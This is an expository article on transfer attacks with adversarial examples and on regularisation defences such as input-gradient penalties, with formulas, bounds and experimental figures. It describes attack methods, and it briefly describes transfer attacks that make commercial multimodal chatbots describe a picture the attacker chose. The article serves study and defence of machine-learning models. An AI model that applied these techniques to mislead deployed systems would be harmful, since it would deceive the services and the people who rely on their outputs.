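# Regularisation as a defence against transferred adversarial examples

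## Transfer attacks and the idea of defending by regularisation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one model will also fool another model whose internals the attacker has never seen. An attacker can therefore attack a commercial system by building examples on their own model. Regularisation is one defence. The defender adds a term to the training objective that makes the model respond less, or less abruptly, to small changes in its input, hoping that altered inputs will then no longer fool it, whichever model they were built on.

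Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, in this way. They did not know the service's model or training data, and its labels differed from those of ImageNet, the public photograph collection their own five networks were trained on. They altered photographs using only those networks and uploaded the results to Clarifai. They altered one photograph, of a rose hip, to make it be classified as a "stupa", a Buddhist shrine. Clarifai labelled the original "fruit", "fall" and "food", and the altered version "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

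By the researchers' own judgement, Clarifai labelled all 100 original photographs correctly. When they used four networks at once to build examples aimed at a chosen label, Clarifai gave 76% of them labels unrelated to the picture and 18% labels close to the chosen one. With a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The changes were not always tiny, and in the experiments without a chosen label they were typically about 23 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Random noise of that size left each of the five networks at least 66% accurate, so the damage came from the direction of the change and not just its size.

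Ten years on, the attack still works on much larger systems. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) use openly available vision encoders to craft images that make commercial multimodal chatbots describe a different picture that the attacker chose.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

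Write $x$ for an input, a list of $n$ numbers such as pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ for its correct label. The attacker submits $x' = x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Two norms are common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which allows a big change to a few pixels if the rest do not change. A budget must be stated with its norm. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses $\varepsilon = 16/255$ in $\ell_\infty$, so each colour value may change by up to 16 out of 255. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 such values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 24.

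An untargeted attack only needs a wrong answer. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, and it is much harder to transfer.

The target model is the model under attack, whether or not the attack is "targeted". In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the examples on a separate surrogate model and uses them unchanged on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides query attacks by whether the target returns confidence scores or only the final label, and notes that recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Papers often call both transfer and query attacks "black-box", although they differ greatly in strength. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries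 and Information* (2018) compares the 18% from the Clarifai experiment with its own query attack, which achieved over 99% in the standard setting but needed many queries. A defence that stops transfer attacks may therefore do little against an attacker who can query the target repeatedly.

Some attacks combine the two. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent a small set of images to a network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, and trained a surrogate on the labels it returned. They then shifted each image in the direction that most changed the surrogate's output, requested labels for the shifted images, and repeated the process. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built on the surrogate. This still counts as a transfer attack because they used the queries to train the surrogate,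 not to adjust the adversarial examples. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) instead assume an attacker who collects similar data independently and cannot query the target.

### Building the examples

Most attacks follow the input gradient. Let $L(x,y)$ be the model's loss, the number that training tries to make small. Its derivative with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small change,

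$$L(x+\delta,y) \approx L(x,y) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x,y).$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the way to make the last term as large as possible is to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

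$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, it changed an ImageNet network's classification of a photograph from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To first order, it raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step is along the gradient itself and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. In both cases, an attack with the same budget raises the loss less when the model's input gradient is small.

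The linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, so stronger attacks take many short steps and recompute the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this, pulling the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ maps a point to the nearest allowed one. Despite the word "descent" in the name, the attacker increases the loss. A transfer attack uses the same formulas with the surrogate's gradient. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, runs 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

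### The first reports of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to report transfer between neural networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained three small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two networks, with different layer sizes, learned from one half of the training images, and the third learned from the other half. Adversarial examples built on the first network fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. The third network already misclassified 2.1% of unaltered test digits, so transfer across training sets was slight at this perturbation size. Enlarging the same changes from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 raised the rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused under 3% errors. Because transfer depends steeply on the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, any figure for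 a defence should be reported with the $\varepsilon$ used.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because models are roughly linear. Such a model adds up its response over all $n$ inputs, so thousands of tiny changes, each with the right sign, make one large change in the output. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that fools one tends to fool another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a test in which a deep network and a simple linear classifier both received adversarial examples generated from the deep network. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples might lie in rare, isolated pockets of the input space.

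Adversarial examples also transfer between models that are not neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, built examples on logistic regression, again with MNIST digits, and found that a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. Deep networks were the most resistant to examples from other kinds of model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using surrogates trained on 800 queries, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

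### Counting a success

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Suppose a target model has a clean accuracy of 80%, meaning that it gets 80% of unaltered inputs right. An attacker who changes nothing at all will then "succeed" on 20% of them. This matters a good deal for regularisation, which can cost accuracy: a defended model would look easier to attack simply because it makes more ordinary mistakes. The surrogate needs the same check, because an input it already gets wrong gives the attack nothing to achieve there. The sound count starts from the set $C$ of inputs that both the surrogate $f_s$ and the target $f_t$ classify correctly before the attack:

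$$T = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in C : f_t(x') \ne y\}\big|}{|C|}, \qquad C = \{(x,y): f_s(x)=f_t(x)=y\}.$$

Liu and colleagues did this by testing only on photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. Papers still differ in how they handle this. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires the target, but not the surrogate, to classify the original input correctly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability* divides by the total number of adversarial examples.

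*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) starts from inputs that both models get right and keeps only the adversarial examples that fool the surrogate. This separates transfer from the strength of the attack, but it can overrate a weak attacker. An attacker who fools the surrogate on only one input in ten scores 100% if all of those examples also fool the target.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports a normalised rate, the transfer success divided by the white-box success on the same target. This rate helps show whether two models share weaknesses, but it is a poor measure of protection. If a defence cuts transfer success from 50% to 20% and white-box success from 100% to 40%, the normalised rate stays at one half, though the attacker now fails far more often. Chatbots that describe images have no fixed label, so the recent work on closed models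 uses another language model to score how closely the answer matches the intended picture. Success rates based on these scores cannot be compared directly with the classifier results.

### Regularisation as a defence

Ordinary training picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Regularisation adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big] + \lambda R(\theta).$$

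$R$ measures some property the defender wants to keep small, and $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts. The most familiar choice is weight decay, where $R$ is the sum of the squared weights.

Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 MNIST experiments hint at how regularisation might affect transfer. They trained linear classifiers with very light and very heavy weight decay. Adversarial examples built on the lightly regularised classifier produced a 22.7% error rate on the heavily regularised one, barely above its 21.2% error rate on unaltered training digits. Examples built on the heavily regularised classifier fooled the lightly regularised one 71.9% of the time, though with changes more than twice as large. Heavy weight decay also greatly reduced accuracy, since an error rate above 20% is very poor for handwritten digits.

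Generic regularisation does not seem to be enough for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave no significant protection. Training with random noise added to the pixels did not help much either, since such noise rarely shifts the input in a harmful direction. The methods relevant here act directly on how the model responds to its input.

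Adversarial training goes about it differently, by training the model on attacks against itself:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with FGSM or PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples. On MNIST, this reduced error under white-box FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the trained network misclassified 19.6% of examples transferred from the undefended network. Any claim that regularisation works as a defence has to be judged against this method.

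People use "smoothness" for two different properties. The first is a small input gradient, which means the loss cannot rise fast from the current input. The second is low curvature, which means the gradient changes slowly as the input moves. A function can easily have one property without the other. A linear function with huge weights has zero curvature, but a tiny step can still change its output enormously. The slope of $0.001\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 0.1, but it reverses over a very short distance. Strictly, only the second property is smoothness. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use the term more loosely. They describe their models as having smooth input gradients, but the penalty they train with acts on gradient size.

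The attacker can move the input by at most $\varepsilon$ and must choose the direction without seeing the target. Intuitively, if the target's loss rises slowly in every direction, all the way out to $\varepsilon$, it hardly matters which surrogate supplied the direction. The defender can control how quickly the target's loss rises, though not which surrogate the attacker uses. Gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves its errors in place, is not enough because a transfer attack never uses the target's gradients.

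Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments support the claim that regularisation is among the most effective defences against transfer attacks. At large perturbation budgets, on three sets of small images, their gradient-penalised networks generally withstood FGSM examples from other models better than adversarially trained networks did, though adversarial training was sometimes slightly ahead at the budgets used in training. However, FGSM is a weak attack, and examples built on the penalised networks fooled all the other models. NIST's review of defences against adversarial examples in general names adversarial training, randomised smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification as the most promising directions, but not input-gradient regularisation.

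## How gradient size, alignment and curvature govern transfer

A transfer attacker uses the surrogate to pick a direction, and the damage depends on how the target's loss changes along that direction. Demontis and colleagues worked out this damage for small changes to the input.

### A formula for the damage

Write $L_s$ and $L_t$ for the losses of the surrogate and the target, and $g_s$ and $g_t$ for their input gradients at the same input $x$. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ and can compute only $g_s$. The best first-order step under this budget goes straight along $g_s$:

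$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2}.$$

The attacker now submits $x+\hat\delta$ to the target. Linearising the target's loss gives

$$L_t(x+\hat\delta,y)-L_t(x,y)\;\approx\;\hat\delta^\top g_t\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|_2}\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled out, because the attacker spends the whole budget however steep the surrogate is. The cosine is at most 1, so the increase is at most $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_2$, which is what a white-box attacker gets by following $g_t$ itself.

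The analysis is similar under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, but the step becomes $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$ and the white-box limit becomes $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_1$. Alignment then depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with more weight on the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

Demontis and colleagues define three measures and average each over many inputs:

- $S = \|g_t\|$, the size of the target's input gradient, in the norm that matches the budget ($\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget, $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$).
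- $R = \cos\theta$, the gradient alignment of the surrogate and the target.
- $V = \mathbb{E}_D[L_s^2]-\mathbb{E}_D[L_s]^2$, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different training sets $D$ from the same source.

$V$ does not appear in the formula, and the argument for it is informal. An attack that takes many steps climbs to a local peak of the surrogate's loss. If training the surrogate on a fresh sample of data would have moved that peak, the peak is probably specific to the surrogate, and the target is unlikely to share it.

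Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the target's gradient size is 4 and the cosine is 0.3. The transfer attack raises the target's loss by $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and a white-box attack raises it by 2.0. If regularisation halves the target's gradient size, the transfer attack adds only 0.3 and the white-box attack 1.0. But if regularisation also makes the target's gradient more like other models' gradients, so that the cosine rises to 0.6, the transfer attack adds 0.6 again, as much as it did before regularisation, while the white-box attack still adds only 1.0.

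Strong regularisation could well bring a model's gradient closer in direction to those of other models trained on the same task. A lightly regularised model fits the quirks of its own training set, so its gradient points in a direction somewhat specific to that model. Strong regularisation suppresses the quirks and leaves the broad pattern that any model of the task learns. On the attacker's side, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that aligning a surrogate with another model also made the surrogate's gradients clearly smaller on 1,000 ImageNet test images.

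The formula also explains why attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the formula uses only the target's gradient size. If two models have gradient sizes 4 and 1, attacks from the second to the first do four times the damage of attacks the other way. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) give this explanation in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* for the asymmetry they found between models of the same architecture.

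Gradient size can be a misleading measure of vulnerability, though. If a two-class model's loss is proportional to its score, as in the attacks of Demontis and colleagues, halving all its scores halves its input gradient. It also halves the rise in loss needed to change the model's answer, so the same adversarial examples fool it. A smaller gradient protects a model only if the correct answer's lead in score does not shrink as much. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare $S$ only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their digit experiment, lightly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

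### Tests on digits and malware

The first experiment used only the 8s and 9s from MNIST. Each target was trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900. The attacks used 1,000 test images, and the whole experiment was repeated on ten random splits. It covered six learning algorithms: linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with a kernel that allows curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each had a lightly and a strongly regularised version with similar clean accuracy. The strongly regularised neural network used a weight decay of 0.01, and the lightly regularised one used none. The attack took many gradient steps, so the experiment also tested whether a formula derived for one small step still holds under a stronger attack.

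Across all pairs of surrogate and target, gradient alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error at $\varepsilon = 1$. For every algorithm with a gradient, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack.

The following results show how much regularising the target helped against transfer at $\varepsilon = 1$. Each averages the published figures over the ten surrogates that have gradients. The arrows run from the lightly to the strongly regularised target.

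| Target | Mean alignment with surrogates | White-box error | Mean transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.24 → 0.61 | 96% → 19% | 18% → 9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 → 0.46 | 89% → 60% | 16% → 14% |
| Ridge classifier | 0.22 → 0.40 | 100% → 83% | 14% → 12% |
| SVM with curved boundary | 0.50 → 0.60 | 17% → 10% | 5% → 5% |
| Neural network | 0.50 → 0.57 | 31% → 21% | 8% → 9% |

Alignment rose in every row, as in the worked example. Regularisation halved the linear SVM's transfer error but cut its white-box error by four fifths. The neural network's white-box error fell by a third, while its transfer error did not fall at all. At $\varepsilon = 2$, weight decay did reduce the network's mean transfer error, from 43% to 37%. White-box results therefore overstate how much this kind of regularisation protects against transfer.

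Strongly regularised models were also better surrogates. At $\varepsilon = 2$, examples built on the strongly regularised linear SVM caused an average error of 69% across all twelve targets, against 22% for the lightly regularised one. For neural networks the figures were 66% and 56%. The strongly regularised surrogates also had lower $V$. The attacker did not need much data either, as examples built on the strongly regularised SVM still caused 64% errors when it was trained on a fifth of the training images.

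The gradient account does not cover random forests, which have no input gradient. At $\varepsilon = 1$, transferred examples made them wrong about half the time, far more often than any other target. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that classified a digit as an 8 whenever a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so the slope at the input doesn't predict the jump.

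The second experiment used Drebin, which contains about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is described by yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and the researchers kept the 5,000 most informative ones. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, so that the malware would still run. The main findings held, but less clearly. Alignment had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratio of transfer to white-box evasion. When the attacker added five features, strong regularisation cut average transfer evasion of the linear SVM from 54% to 17%. For the neural network, transfer evasion stayed at about 19%, while white-box evasion fell from 57% to 35%. The strongly regularised network also missed 11% of unaltered malware, compared with 5% for the network without strong regularisation, so part of its 19% was ordinary error. Random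 forests did well this time, since changing a few features rarely affects every tree.

These models were small, and "complexity" mostly meant how strongly the researchers had regularised them. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on real computer-vision services, argues that surrogates of different depths from one network family are a better test of complexity in real settings.

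The evidence on alignment is firmer because researchers have varied alignment directly. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Training pushed the two networks' input gradients towards parallel in eight pairs and towards perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

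Alignment is a property of a pair of models, so a defender can learn little about the target alone from a failed transfer attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* makes this point about programs that detect faked images, where a low success rate may only mean that the attacker chose an incompatible surrogate. Compatibility also depended on the attack. A shared network architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

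A cosine also affects transfer when the attacker changes a network's internal representation instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) analyses two networks that compute the same function, but with the internal features of one rotated relative to the other's. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly between them. An attack on the internal features damages the second network only in proportion to the cosine between the original and rotated directions, which is usually close to zero in a space with many dimensions.

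### When the loss curves

The formula treats the target's loss as a straight slope. To see how wrong that can be, let $\beta$ be the smallest number for which

$$\|\nabla_x L_t(x_1,y)-\nabla_x L_t(x_2,y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

holds for all pairs of inputs and all labels. A small $\beta$ means that the gradient changes slowly, which is smoothness in the strict sense. The straight-line estimate is then wrong by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, so the surrogate's step changes the target's loss by an amount between

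$$\varepsilon S R-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon S R+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2 .$$

Doubling the budget doubles the first term and quadruples the second. In the worked example, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and an estimated rise of 0.6, a target with $\beta = 0.8$ has a true rise between 0.5 and 0.7. With $\beta = 8$ the range is −0.4 to 1.6, so the gradients at the starting point are of little use for predicting what the attack will do.

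Orthogonal gradients therefore don't guarantee safety. Suppose an input has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and the target's loss near the origin is $10u^2+v$ plus a constant. Its gradient at the origin points along $v$. A surrogate whose gradient points along $u$ has a cosine of zero with it, so the formula gives no increase. But a step of 0.5 from the origin along $u$ raises the target's loss by 2.5, which equals $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ with $\beta = 20$. A white-box attacker who takes one step of the same size along the target's own gradient gains only 0.5, so following that gradient doesn't set an upper limit on the increase when the loss is curved.

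Something like this seems to happen in large networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five ImageNet networks were nearly orthogonal, yet a single step along one network's gradient cut another network's accuracy from 100% to between 7% and 25%. The size of the step partly explains this. Their average change of about 23 levels per colour value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 35 for a 224-by-224 image. At that length, a step whose cosine with the other network's gradient is only 0.02 raises that network's loss by 0.7 times the size of its gradient. A cosine of 0.02 is also well above the roughly 0.0026 that two random directions would typically have.

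Curvature probably accounts for some of the rest. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and along a random direction, and plotted where each network's answer changed. The networks' boundaries lined up closely, even though their gradients were nearly orthogonal. The image also reached the boundary much sooner when moved backwards along the gradient than when moved in the random direction, even though moving backwards at first makes the correct label more likely. They attributed this to the gradient turning sharply as the change to the image gets larger.

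### An upper and a lower bound

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) uses gradient size, alignment and curvature in two theorems about how often transfer can happen. It counts a transfer when both models classify the original input correctly and both misclassify the altered one. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) instead counts only inputs where the attack has already fooled the surrogate.

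The upper bound for untargeted attacks is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\le\;\frac{\bar L_s+\bar L_t}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+R_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}\,.$$

$\bar L_s$ and $\bar L_t$ are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs. $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on any unaltered input, so it is large when both models confidently reject every wrong label. $B$ is an upper bound on the size of both models' gradients at every input and for every label. $R_{\max}$ is the largest gradient alignment at any input. The bound holds only when both models satisfy the smoothness condition with the same $\beta$ and the denominator is positive.

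The proof uses the fact that, to fool both models, the attacker's change must raise both losses at once. If the angle between the two gradients is $\theta$, the best compromise direction bisects it, and on at least one model the attacker gets at most a fraction $\cos(\theta/2)=\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$ of the full increase. The loss of a wrong label can also fall by up to $\varepsilon B$, which gives the 1 in the bracket. After allowing for curvature, the attack can work only on inputs where one of the models already had a fairly high loss on the correct label, and few inputs can meet that condition if the average loss is low.

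For perpendicular gradients the fraction is 0.71. Making parallel gradients perpendicular therefore lowers the term $2\varepsilon B$ only to $1.71\varepsilon B$, while halving their size lowers it to $\varepsilon B$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $B=4$, $\beta=0.8$, $L_{\min}=5$ and both average losses are 0.05, at most 12.5% of attacks transfer when the gradients are parallel. The limit falls to 7.2% for perpendicular gradients and to 3.6% for parallel gradients of half the size. If $\beta$ is 8 instead, the denominator is negative for gradients of the original size, whether parallel or perpendicular, and the formula gives no limit.

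The lower bound gives the rate of transfer that the attacker can count on:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)-(e_s+e_t)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_s(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_t}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_t}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}\,.$$

The attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\alpha$. The error rates on unaltered inputs are $e_s$ and $e_t$, and $R_{\min}$ is the smallest gradient alignment at any input. The two remaining quantities measure how far the attacker has to push:

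$$c_s=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_s(x',y')-L_s(x,y)-\frac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2}{\|\nabla_x L_s(x,y)\|_2},\qquad c_t=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}L_t(x',y')-L_t(x,y)+\frac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2}{\|\nabla_x L_t(x,y)\|_2}.$$

In both fractions, $x'$ is the altered input and $y'$ runs over the wrong labels. The numerator is how much the correct label's loss must rise for some wrong label to have a lower loss, adjusted for curvature. Dividing by the gradient size turns this rise into a distance. So $c_s$ is the shortest push along the surrogate's gradient that could cause an error on at least one input, and $c_t$ is a push along the target's gradient long enough to cause an error on every input.

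When $\beta$ falls, the curvature allowances shrink, $c_s$ rises and $c_t$ falls, so the lower bound rises. The upper bound falls as $\beta$ does. Smoothness therefore narrows the range of possible transfer rates and makes the rate depend more on gradient alignment. If the gradients point in different directions, smoothness keeps them that way out to distance $\varepsilon$, and few attacks transfer. Smoothness can help attacks transfer when the gradients are aligned, because it removes curvature that might have stopped them.

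The simpler estimate $\varepsilon SR-\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ gives the same result for a single input. With high alignment and low curvature, a step along the surrogate's gradient is certain to raise the target's loss by nearly $\varepsilon S$. If that increase is enough to overcome the correct label's lead, the attack must work on both models. Lowering only the curvature makes this outcome more certain, so a defender has to lower $S$ as well. Adversarially trained models may be a real example. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer easily between them, and attributes this to the models relying on the same meaningful regions of the image.

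### Worst cases and real networks

Nearly every quantity in the two theorems is a maximum or minimum over all inputs, which usually makes the bounds vacuous for real networks. Every network in this field misclassifies some inputs. If a ten-class network misclassifies even one, it gives some wrong label a probability of at least one tenth, so with the usual cross-entropy loss $L_{\min}$ is at most $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. In the example above, perpendicular gradients alone subtract 3.4 from $L_{\min}$, so the bound guarantees nothing once the network misclassifies a single input.

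Most image networks have no finite smoothness constant $\beta$ because they use ReLU units. These output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang et al., 2023) uses a local version of smoothness that measures curvature only at the data points, where it is never larger than $\beta$.

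The lower bound is uninformative even in the easiest case, where the surrogate and the target are the same model, there are no clean errors and the attack always works. Transfer is then certain, but the bound reduces to $1-(\varepsilon-c_s)/(\varepsilon-c_t)$, which is never above zero because $c_s$ is a minimum and $c_t$ a maximum of almost the same quantity. For the bound to be positive, the target's hardest input would have to be easier to push over the boundary than the surrogate's easiest one. The theorem therefore does not establish that any realistic pair of smooth, aligned models shares attacks, and that conclusion has to come from the single-input estimate and from experiments.

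Researchers still make assumptions of this kind. A 2026 attack on commercial chatbots by Jia and colleagues matches image regions between the altered and the intended picture. Their proof that this matching method has an advantage covers only one gradient step, on a target whose gradient changes at a limited rate. They present it as a conditional result that fits their measurements.

The theorems have been more useful as a guide to what to try. Yang and colleagues trained groups of networks that vote together, once with a penalty on gradient alignment alone and once with a smoothness penalty added. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, robust accuracy under a white-box PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 was 0% with the alignment penalty alone and 50.5% with both penalties. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the figures were 0% and 93%. Low alignment alone did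 not protect these networks. But the smoothness penalty acts on the largest gradient size near each training image, not on how fast the gradient changes, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of low curvature from that of small gradients.

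## Penalising the input gradient

The most direct way to make a target's gradients small is to add their size to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced the penalty in the early 1990s under the name double backpropagation. They used a squared-error loss and aimed to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist attacks. Their networks ended up with smaller weights, which kept the units in the nearly linear part of their range more of the time. Lyu, Huang and Liang proposed a family of gradient penalties against adversarial examples in 2015. In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez tested Drucker and Le Cun's penalty as a defence, with cross-entropy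 in place of squared error.

### One training step

Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the network's operations to find how the loss depends on each weight. With the penalty, a training step needs this procedure twice:

1. A forward pass computes the loss on a batch of labelled inputs.
2. A first backward pass computes the input gradient $g=\nabla_x L$. The software records every operation of this pass, as it did for the forward pass.
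3. The program squares and adds up the entries of $g$, multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, and adds the result to the loss.
4. A second backward pass runs through all the recorded operations and gives the derivative of the total with respect to the weights.
5. The optimiser updates the weights.

The penalty's share of the update comes from

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\lambda\|g\|_2^2\big)=2\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} g .$$

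The matrix $\partial g/\partial\theta$ contains mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. For a network with 25 million weights and 150,528 input values, it would have nearly four trillion entries. The software never builds it, because the update needs only its product with $g$, which the second backward pass computes directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which penalises gradients at a network's internal layers, gives the whole procedure in a few lines of code.

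### The link with adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the budget. If the loss is nearly straight out to $\varepsilon$, that maximum has a simple form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\delta^\top g\;=\;L(x,y)+\varepsilon\|g\|_* .$$

The dual norm $\|g\|_*$ of the input gradient $g$ is the largest value of $\delta^\top g$ over perturbations $\delta$ with norm at most 1. It is the $\ell_1$ norm when perturbations are bounded in $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ norm when they are bounded in $\ell_2$. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus the penalty $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, so a defender who expects $\ell_\infty$ attacks should penalise the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient.

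Double backpropagation squares the norm, and this formula does not. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the squared version by letting the attacker make a change of any size but charging $\|\delta\|^2/(2\tau)$ for it. On a straight loss the attacker's best net gain is $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. If the second derivative of the loss is at most $C$ in every direction, the gain is at most

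$$\frac{\tau}{2(1-\tau C)}\,\|g\|_*^2 ,\qquad \tau C<1 .$$

A loss that can curve more therefore calls for a stronger penalty, and once $\tau$ reaches $1/C$ the argument gives no limit at all.

Finlay and Oberman also give a condition under which no attack can succeed. Let $m(x)$ be the correct label's lead over the best wrong label, and let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the lead can fall below its straight-line estimate for changes up to $\varepsilon$. The model stays correct throughout the budget if

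$$m(x) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon).$$

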